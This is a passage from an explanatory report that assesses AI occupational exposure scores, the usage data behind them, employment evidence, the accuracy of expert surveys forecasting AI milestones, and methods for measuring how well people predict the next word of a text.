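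Language models do cognitive work, so any good measure of a job's exposure to them has to correlate with how cognitive the job is. A correlation of 0.70 also leaves about half the variation in the GPT-4 score unexplained by the cognitive index, though for the Felten score only about 28% is unexplained. Rai's result is therefore compatible with the scores being right about what AI can do, but it means that researchers can't attribute a difference between high-scoring and low-scoring jobs to AI until they have ruled out everything else that separates office work from manual work.

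Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's more specific index correlates strongly with the scores of Rock and colleagues overall, but it ranks power plant operators and railway conductors much higher, because they do monitoring and control work that software can simulate and check. It ranks musicians, chief executives and microbiologists lower, partly because their results are harder to verify or their work requires a body.

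### What people use chatbots for

Records of AI use offer a way to check the ratings without relying on anyone's opinion of a task description. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure called "observed exposure", which combines Rock and colleagues' ratings with the company's records of how people use Claude.

A task counts as covered if Rock and colleagues rated it feasible and Claude's traffic includes enough work-related use for it. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they use Claude to help with get half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average these weights over an occupation's tasks, in proportion to the time each takes. Suppose an archive assistant spends 40% of the week on letters, which users delegate entirely, and 20% on catalogue searches, which they use Claude to help with. If no other task is covered, the assistant's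 observed exposure is 40% plus half of 20%, or 50%.

For computer and mathematical occupations, the ratings give a theoretical coverage of 94%, but observed coverage is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed coverage, at 75%, and 30% of all workers have none. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. But the gap is a poor measure of that distance, because the data don't include programmers who use ChatGPT instead of Claude, and an occupation in which everyone used Claude for help with every task would still score only 50%.

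Tasks that Rock and colleagues had rated as feasible account for 97% of observed chatbot use. This gives the ratings some support, but it is not a hard test to pass, because physical tasks such as bricklaying would be missing from chatbot use anyway. The combined score can't test the ratings further, because it is partly calculated from them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the same objection to using such a hybrid score as independent evidence of adoption.

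Massenkoff and McCrory also compared observed exposure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, but it had no such relationship with the ratings alone. They call the association slight, and because it is between two forecasts, it doesn't show whether either matched what happened.

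One company's customers also differ from the workforce as a whole. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its business traffic, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. Yin and Ogut estimated the relationship between exposure and employment ten times, changing only the usage data, and the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. When they used Claude's consumer and business data separately, the estimate was negative for the consumer data and positive, but not statistically significant, for the business data.

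They then replaced each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment. This reduced the estimate based on Anthropic's measure by 93%. The estimate based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, fell by 42%. The relationship with the Bureau's projections also weakened by nearly half.

The correction moves customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top, largely because so many people do those jobs. A government deciding where to spend retraining money may want such a ranking, but a cashier who wants to know how much of the work AI can do would learn more from a score that ignores how many cashiers there are.

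*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) presents an index built from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT. A language model judged 789,768 of the English conversations relevant to work, and the researchers matched each with up to three O*NET tasks. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with 4% in an earlier Anthropic study.

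The tenfold difference doesn't mean that Anthropic exaggerated. WildChat has fewer conversations, so Somerstep and colleagues had to adjust the threshold for counting a task as used, and many of its conversations involve older models such as GPT-3.5. Matching conversations to tasks also introduces errors. For example, the index shows unexpectedly high use in protective services, the group that includes police officers and guards, because O*NET lists translation among that group's tasks, so translating a business letter can count as use in that group.

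### What a median of ranks can repair

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five imperfect measures in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which assigns 831 occupations to four groups, from low to very high exposure, to help people plan careers. Three of the measures rate what AI could do: the scores of Felten, Raj and Seamans, those of Rock and colleagues, and a set made by applying Rock and colleagues' rubric with GPT-3.5. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, use records of chatbot use.

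The sources use different scales, so the Bureau converts every score to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score in the same source. For each occupation, it takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. A clustering algorithm then groups occupations with similar pairs of medians. Where a source lacks an occupation, the Bureau predicts the missing rank from the other sources and the occupation's broad group, as it did for 211 of the 4,155 pairs of occupation and source.

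Ranking removes differences in strictness. If one model gave every occupation half the exposure that another did, the two would produce identical ranks. Taking the median also limits the effect of one source that differs sharply from the others. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20 gets 0.80, and would still get 0.80 if the lowest rank were zero.

The Bureau can't tell from the ranks whether the outlying source was the correct one. Two of the three theoretical sources share a rubric, so their agreement can pull the median away from the third even if the rubric is wrong. Anthropic's measure also depends on Rock and colleagues' ratings, so that rubric affects three of the five sources. With only two usage sources, the median is their midpoint. Ranks of 0.90 and 0.20 give 0.55, which is far from both.

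Converting scores to ranks also discards the amount of exposure. If every occupation's exposure doubled, no rank would change. Ties can make small differences look large. If a quarter of occupations had no observed use, they would all rank at 0, and the next occupation up would rank at 0.25 even if people hardly used AI for it.

BLS itself states most of these limits. It says the categories are relative, don't distinguish between automating work and helping workers do it, and don't forecast employment, wages or adoption. It also notes that the theoretical sources are based on AI capabilities as of mid-2023 at the latest, so the median can't update the ratings.

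### Jobs once at high risk

Older ratings can be checked against later employment. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* covers about a decade from 2012. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk jobs, so high-risk employment ended about 10% below where it would have been had it grown at the same rate as low-risk employment. The ranking therefore helped predict which jobs would grow more slowly, but it would have been wrong to expect the high-risk jobs to disappear.

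Across countries, however, employment rose everywhere, and it rose more in countries with higher automation risk in 2012. The two findings are compatible because a growing economy can add jobs of every kind while the mix shifts away from the risky ones. But a government that used the national risk figure to forecast total employment would have got the direction wrong.

*Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, a research paper from Cedefop, followed occupations that earlier researchers had classed as fully automatable. Five years after the predictions, these occupations were more likely than others to have grown slowly or shrunk, but the average decline was 2%.

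Neither result refutes Frey and Osborne, who did not forecast job losses and whose "decade or two" runs until 2033. Slower growth in high-risk jobs does not validate their method either, because economists already expected routine work to shrink. The probabilities are useful only if they predict better than simply dividing jobs into routine and non-routine.

Anthropic's researchers mention a similar earlier case, in which a prominent study judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to being moved abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs had healthy employment growth.

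### Young workers in exposed jobs

There has been less time to test the newer ratings, and the strongest evidence for them concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's exposure scores.

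They found that total employment in these firms rose by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% with data to July 2025. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving.

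GPT-4 made its ratings in 2023, before most of this happened. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues use other exposure measures. It is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to replace work, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain.

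Other findings make AI a less certain cause. Frank and colleagues used Rock and colleagues' scores to study unemployment risk and found, in the words of their title, that *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the divergence in their data predates ChatGPT. They answer that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it.

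Their gap also shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require, much as Rai's pay association changed when he controlled for cognitive content. As they point out, education could be a rival explanation or the channel through which AI has its effect. Controlling for education can't distinguish between these, because if AI mainly affects work that people learn from textbooks, removing the effect of education also removes part of AI's effect. The gap is larger in the ADP firms than in national surveys.

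Anthropic used its own measure of exposure and found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. It also found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this result is barely statistically significant. Such a drop might not show up as unemployment among exposed workers, because a graduate who never gets a first job may return to study or stop looking, and official statistics can't assign someone without a previous job to an exposed occupation.

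Remote work is another possible cause. A study described in the Financial Times found that it explains the decline in entry-level hiring better than AI does. That study counted job adverts offering remote or hybrid work. Others had relied on judgements of which jobs people could do remotely, and those judgements are open to the same doubts as exposure ratings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work. Brookings, a US think tank, adds that tariffs, reliance on immigrant workers and over-hiring during the pandemic may also vary with exposure.

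The GPT-4 scores identify a group of occupations in which young people's prospects have worsened since 2022. How much of that is due to AI is still an open question, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive.

### What would refute a rating?

Defenders of the ratings can reply that outcomes like these are irrelevant, because Rock and colleagues rated the technology's potential and did not say that anyone would use it. *GPTs are GPTs* sets out these limits, and *AI Exposure Scores* criticises other researchers for sometimes leaving them out when they reuse the scores. For example, Rock and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed. Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for this, but still thinks the rating is correct in theory. Legal constraints or the need for a person to check the result could explain the lack of use, so slow adoption alone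 can't refute the rating.

The defence is sound, but if low use doesn't count against a rating of potential, the rating can't forecast use, still less job losses. To forecast use from potential, forecasters need a further claim about how fast adoption follows, and the evidence for one is mixed. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that between 2010 and 2023 demand for labour fell in tasks after their exposure to AI rose above that of other tasks. But their measure varies between firms and over time, unlike a single rating of an occupation. Of the four models that Yin and colleagues compared, the oldest, GPT-4, gave the scores closest to measured use. The newer models may have overestimated, or people may not yet be using all that the newer systems can do.

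Equitable Growth, a US research organisation, goes further, arguing that nobody can yet know whether current exposure estimates are correct because there is no evidence to compare them with. That is true of predictions about the labour market, but less so of claims about which tasks machines could do, which researchers can test by having a machine attempt the tasks.

Somerstep and colleagues tried this for nine occupations. They generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios from O*NET tasks and gave them to an agent running on Kimi K2.5, a language model. The agent correctly made about 60% of the required tool calls, such as looking up a record with the right details, and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended sequence of steps. But Kimi also wrote the scenarios and simulated the software and the user, and a language model graded the agent's work. No worker attempted the same scenarios,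 so the results can't show whether the agent would have halved the time a worker needed. Experiments that give some workers an AI tool and withhold it from others can measure the time saved directly, but each covers only one or a few kinds of work.

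## How well do experts forecast when machines will do a task?

Most exposure ratings give no date for when machines will do a task, but a government planning ten years of training needs one. AI researchers have forecast such dates in large surveys since 2016, and some of the dates in the early surveys have now passed.

### From a capability to a question

A forecaster needs a named task, a standard to meet, limits on time and cost, and an observation that would settle the question. Nobody could score a forecast that machines will be "good at housework" by 2030, because people would disagree about what counts. *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, from the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, lists 32 tasks written with these requirements in mind. The group used all of them in its 2016 survey.

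One item is to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". This specifies the task, the standard and a time limit. A judge could check most of it with a stopwatch, but someone would first have to measure how fast the median employee folds, as a human baseline. The item sets no cost limit, so a million-dollar robot that met the standard would count.

Phone banking is harder to judge. The machine must serve callers as well as human operators do, including with one-off requests such as ordering a replacement card, without annoying them more. A judge would have to compare many callers' reactions to the machine and to human operators, and decide how many one-off requests the machine may fail. A bank could collect such data but has little reason to publish them.

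The item on composing a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" looks easier to judge, because the chart is public. A machine's song that reached the chart would show that machines can do the task, unless it got there only because people were curious about a machine's song. But a song could be good enough and still miss the chart because it lacked a famous singer or a marketing budget.

The 2016 survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe this if no laboratory tries the task. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that instead asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public". Outsiders can check whether that has happened, but forecasters must also guess which projects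 laboratories will take up.

### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be more likely to respond. On average, respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field than a sample of nonrespondents, but neither characteristic predicted how soon they expected advanced AI.

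Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. Some named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others gave the probability that it would happen within fixed numbers of years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. That year may not match any respondent's own estimate. If half the respondents gave an event a 90% chance by 2040 and the other half gave it 10%, the average would be 50% in 2040, although no respondent thought the chance was close to 50%.

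The survey's main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The average forecast gave this a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected it in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74.

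Grace and her co-authors asked a subset of respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As a group, these respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening within 122 years, or by 2138.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the date experts forecast for occupations should be no later than the date they forecast for tasks. In all four surveys that asked both questions, the date for occupations was more than half a century later.

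| Survey | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | 104 or 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers. The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian report on AI Impacts' latest survey. The two sources for 2022 differ by a year on the date for tasks.

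*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the 2023 gap look more reasonable than it is by using an older survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence. That definition requires machines only to carry out most professions about as well as a typical human, which is easier than automating every occupation. Grace and her co-authors had deliberately replaced that definition with the more demanding "every task", so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

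The answers about single occupations show the same problem. In 2016, the respondents educated in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, but expected automating AI researchers to take 109. AI research consists of tasks, so these forecasts can't both be right. Perhaps "every task" makes people think about the technology's general trend, while "occupation" makes them think of a colleague and everything that colleague does in a week. Respondents may also have considered what employers would let machines do, despite instructions to consider only feasibility. Portfolio reports that the latest survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large either.

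Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In both 2016 and 2019, researchers who named a year for a given probability expected advanced AI sooner than those who gave a probability for a given year. Zhang and colleagues report that the first group's predicted times were 57% shorter in 2019, but 0.57 is a coefficient from a regression on the logarithm of the number of years, and it corresponds to a reduction of about 43% (e^−0.57 = 0.57). The same calculation for 2016 gives about 29%. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested, though the 2016 survey found similar effects in all its prediction questions.

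Respondents also seem insensitive to how hard the target is. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks (those in O*NET) better than the median person paid to do them. That is much easier than the 2016 survey's target, which was to do every task better and more cheaply than any worker. Yet the 2019 survey gave a date of 2060, while their reanalysis of the 2016 answers gave 2058. The surveys were three years apart and had different respondents, but the easier target should still have produced an earlier date unless opinion had become more pessimistic.

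A single median year from such a survey is therefore a poor basis for a plan. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range, from a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. A range shows more of the uncertainty, but the average of two contradictory answers isn't necessarily closer to the truth than either. Surveys are safer to compare when the wording stayed the same, as it mostly did in AI Impacts' own series. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey had changed many of the questions.

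### How the milestones turned out

Forecasts for the 32 tasks on AI Impacts' list are easier to check than forecasts of full automation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 respondents had expected machines to manage about 3.9 of the tasks by January 2022, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7. They judged that machines had managed two. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon, beat top poker players in July 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on Atari video games in March 2020.

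The respondents expected more milestones to be met than were, though the difference was not statistically significant. But both of the milestones that Zhang and colleagues counted as met came sooner than forecast. How much sooner depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and her co-authors averaged the respondents' curves, while Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that determine each curve's shape, which reduces the influence of extreme answers.

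| Milestone | 50% date, averaged curves | 50% date, median method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | Start of 2020 | Mid-2021 | July 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | Late 2033 | March 2020 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Mid-2020 | Not met by June 2022 |

The direction of each error is the same under both methods, but the size depends on the method. Applied to the same answers, one method makes the Atari forecast about five years too late and the other makes it more than thirteen years too late. Anyone who cites the Atari result as proof that experts badly underestimate AI should say which method produced the figure.

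Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, shows how hard it can be to judge whether a task was "feasible" by a forecast date. The 2016 respondents expected machines to master it sooner than any other milestone. University groups with less computing power won most of the yearly contests, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large company could perhaps have mastered the game but that none had tried. The contest's organisers thought that current methods were badly suited to it. The forecast was wrong if the organisers are right, but may have been right if large companies had simply not tried. According to *Atari early*, the contest's website cited the survey to urge entrants to do better, so the forecast may have affected the outcome.

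Levermore (2023) graded the same list in March 2023 on AI Impacts' website. He judged that the experts had expected nine milestones by then and that machines had met ten. Language models improved a great deal in the fourteen months after January 2022, but part of the jump from two to ten comes from differences in how the judges graded the milestones. Zhang and colleagues had noted that existing systems might be able to write a good school essay or read aloud like a voice actor, but they knew of nobody who had tested recent models on those tasks, so they left such milestones unresolved.

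Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for a milestone that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything correspondingly sooner. The timing of their forecasts was therefore about right on average.

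Levermore calls this a fairly good job, which is generous for the forecasts of individual milestones. If he scored all 32, a forecaster who knew only that ten would happen, and gave each a probability of 10/32, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody in 2016 knew the total, so predicting it was an achievement, but the experts did little better than that forecaster at telling which milestones would come first. If one milestone comes early and another comes late, the predicted total can still be right, but a plan to retrain copywriters or warehouse staff depends on which tasks machines will do first.

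The score is also sensitive to individual verdicts. Two days after publishing, Levermore changed his verdicts on playing StarCraft, a strategy game, and on explaining a machine's moves in games, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft item required a machine to beat the best human players at least half the time from a video of the screen. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on a European server but did not beat the very best. Some judges could count that as a narrow failure and others as effectively a success.

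*Through a Glass Darkly*, a separate grading of the list in Asterisk magazine, warns that deciding when a machine first succeeded at a task is hard and subjective. It counts phone banking as not yet achieved and gives the experts' median date for it as 2022. Grace and her co-authors' averaged curves give 2024 for the same milestone, so whether the experts' forecast has already missed can depend on which date the grader uses.

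### Later milestones

Evidence from the later surveys is thinner. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 respondents expected 1.65 of their milestones to be met by January 2022, and one was, again the Atari milestone. Only five or six months before DeepMind announced its result, respondents had given that milestone a 50% chance of being met by 2024. They were close to the research but did not foresee that success was imminent. Still, their forecast left a real chance of an early result, so one early result can't refute it.

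They had also moved their forecasts earlier for 13 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys, even though public achievement is a harder standard than feasibility. The forecast date for a machine-written *New York Times* bestseller became about 25 years earlier, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, about 29 years earlier. Revisions that large within three years mean that at least one of the two forecasts for each task was wrong by many years.

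The 2022 survey ended in August, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forum users who took a quick, informal look at its data found that respondents had put several language milestones about five years away, including some that the users thought ChatGPT met within months. They also found that some forecasts had improved, with the median falling from ten years to roughly five for a Top 40 song and from ten years to roughly three for answering open-ended factual questions. The users did not agree on how bad the forecasts were.

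In the 2023 survey, researchers gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model. It is too early for a final count of how many were met. The long-range forecasts changed more between 2022 and 2023, when the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts may have contributed to this shift by expanding the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, but both dates moved earlier again in 2024, when it also used six venues.

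### The 2024 survey and the forecasting panel

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The forecast date for machines doing all tasks was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 18 years away in this one. Forecasters who use all their evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, and these dates have moved earlier every time. However, most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the next survey may not move the same way. Zhang and colleagues recontacted 49 of the 2016 respondents and found that the group's date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant.

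The sample may also have left out many of those who know most about current systems. AI Impacts drew it from publication lists, and the leading AI companies now publish less in the venues those lists cover. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Including more company researchers would probably have made the forecast dates earlier. It is less clear that the dates would have been more accurate, because people at these companies see unreleased systems but also stand to gain financially and professionally from rapid progress.

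*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found a similar division. More than half of the company's employees think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers think so about their own jobs. Both groups could be right, because Anthropic employs many programmers and most workers have other jobs. Different jobs can't explain why 91% of the staff but only 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030.

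The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, is building a more systematic record through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the panel asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for numerical forecasts, then measures their accuracy over time. Asking the same panel repeatedly should help show whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered, which has been difficult to tell from the AI Impacts surveys.

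Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's questions. For example, the experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's was 10%. But the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. The experts also disagree widely with each other, so a group that acts on their median forecast is using a number that many of them reject. In 2025, one quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

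Forecasts of AI-assisted hours concern adoption, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't show that the experts can date automatability.

### Is an unreliable date better than none?

Skeptics of expert dates can point to the framing effects, the regional differences and the influence of the method used to combine the answers. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant relationship between a respondent's forecasts for the milestones and the same person's date for human-level machine intelligence. Accurate forecasts for milestones such as laundry and poker would therefore lend little credibility to a date for full automation.

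Defenders of these forecasts usually reply that combining many forecasts cancels individual errors, and that a government has to assume something about the future anyway. The best support for this comes from short-range questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored forecasts about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had been resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

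Spreading probability evenly over the whole range of possible answers is close to making no forecast. About 70% of the combined predictions did better than that. Open Philanthropy reported an average score of 0.70, where 0 means no better than the even spread. The average on all of Metaculus's resolved numerical questions was 2.17, so the AI forecasts did contain information, but less than the site's forecasts usually do. These scores are for predictions at the close of each question, when users had the most evidence.

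No comparable test exists for dates decades away. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters (people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions) in an earlier tournament gave a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and fully, or to transform the world to a similar degree, would exist by 2070. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks by 2047. The definitions differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain so large a disagreement, and nobody has tested superforecasters over such a long period.

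Beating an even spread is also a low standard. Grace and her co-authors cite a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The same could be true in AI, where researchers can extrapolate from trends such as falling prediction loss. The milestone surveys' forecasts were never compared with such extrapolations, so we can't tell from them whether asking hundreds of researchers improves on extrapolating from past results.

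## How good are people at next-word prediction?

To compare a language model's prediction loss with human ability, researchers need to know what loss a person would get on the same text. The experts in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey thought it feasible to collect this data. But people can't state the probabilities that log loss requires, so researchers have to infer them from guesses, bets or comparisons. The most direct test suggests that people are worse at predicting text than small language models that wrote poorly.

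### Log loss and perplexity

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. The log loss for a token is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss for a text is the average over its tokens.

Suppose a predictor gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. The losses are 1, 2 and about 6.6 bits, which average about 3.2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average, or about 9.3. The predictor did as well as someone who spread probability evenly over about nine words each time.

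The surprising third word accounts for more than two-thirds of the total loss. If the predictor had given it a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the perplexity would have been about 4.3. A probability of zero would have made the loss infinite. To score well, a predictor must therefore know which words are likely and also be well calibrated, so that words it gives a 10% chance come next about 10% of the time.

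Top-1 accuracy, a simpler measure, is the share of tokens for which the predictor's top guess is correct. People can take this test by guessing one word at a time, but the score doesn't reflect how sure they were or what other words they thought possible.

Log loss is much harder to measure for people. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities that add up to 1. Asking only for the probability of the right token doesn't work either, because the question reveals the answer.

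### Shannon's guessing game

The first way around this problem comes from Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon wanted to measure the entropy of English, which is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities of the language. He reduced the text to 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. His subject saw the text so far and guessed the next symbol until she got it right, and Shannon counted her guesses. In one passage of 102 symbols, a subject was right on the first guess 79 times and on the second guess 8 times.

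The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage. If the subject had a twin who always guessed in the same order, the twin could rebuild the text from the numbers alone. Shannon could therefore use the frequencies of the numbers to set limits on the entropy of the text. If qᵢ is the share of symbols that took *i* guesses, the limits are:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

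An invented example shows where the two limits come from. Suppose a guesser gets 80% of letters on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. Someone who always gave the first choice a probability of 80% and the second 20% would have a loss of 0.72 bits, the upper limit. But the guesser may be certain of 60% of the letters and see two equally likely candidates for each of the rest. The first guess would still be right 80% of the time, but the average uncertainty would be only 0.4 bits, the lower limit.

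Shannon took his main samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the lower and upper limits on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He warned of considerable sampling error. He had proved the lower limit only for an ideal guesser, though rough calculations persuaded him that it held for his data.

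These numbers are bounds on the entropy of English, though people often quote them as the range of human performance. The upper bound is the loss of someone who ranks the letters as the subject did and assigns the correct fixed probability to each rank. The subject never stated any probabilities, and if she had been badly calibrated, her own loss could have been well above 1.3 bits.

Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, repeated Shannon's game online. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. By their count, Shannon had 1,600 predictions from one person, his wife. Accuracy on the first guess rose with the amount of text people had seen, reaching nearly 80% at 100 characters. This agrees with Shannon's result, but a smaller study in 1998 found no improvement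 in the upper limit on entropy beyond 32 characters.

The lowest upper limit they measured directly was 1.41 bits per character. They also drew random sets of sessions from their data to see what a smaller experiment would have found. With 100 sessions, the estimate averaged 1.34 bits, and 90% of the estimates fell between 1.12 and 1.47. With 1,000 sessions, the average was 1.41. Small samples miss some of the rare letters that take many guesses, so they make English look more predictable than it is. Shannon's 1.3 may therefore have been too low.

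Ren and colleagues' headline estimate is lower still, at 1.22 bits. They used only the 1,000 sessions in which people needed the fewest guesses, reasoning that entropy concerns the best possible prediction. But this selection also favours easy sentences and lucky guesses, and the researchers could not stop people from looking up the sentence. The 1.41 bits from all sessions is more useful for judging how well people usually predict, even though some of those players may have been careless or not fluent in English.

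### Betting on the next letter

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, obtained probabilities by having people bet on the next symbol. In each round, the subject divided all of their capital among the 27 possible symbols, and the bet on the right one paid 27 for 1. Someone who put half of their capital on the right symbol ended the round with 13.5 times what they started it with.

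The subject's final capital gives the log loss exactly. Each round multiplies the capital by 27 times the fraction staked on the right symbol, so a subject who starts with 1 and has S after *n* symbols has a loss of log₂ 27 − (log₂ S)/n bits per symbol. Someone who always stakes half on the right symbol has a loss of about 4.75 − 3.75 = 1 bit per symbol, which matches −log₂ 0.5. The game also gives subjects a reason to bet according to their real beliefs, because they should expect that to make their capital grow fastest in the long run.

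Ren and colleagues report that twelve subjects bet on 75 characters from the Jefferson biography, with losses ranging from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Two others bet on 220 characters from a psychology book and had losses of 1.26 and 1.30. Unlike Shannon's limits, these figures are human log losses, and they include the extra loss from betting too much on the wrong letter.

The twelve subjects averaged 1.59 bits and spent about five hours each on those 75 characters. A researcher later tested a neural network on the same passage, after letting it read the book up to that point. It scored 1.44 bits with its settings fixed and 1.31 when it could keep adapting to the author's style. Both scores beat the average subject and came close to the best one. Seventy-five characters are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is a rare case in which people and a machine both gave probabilities for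 the same text.

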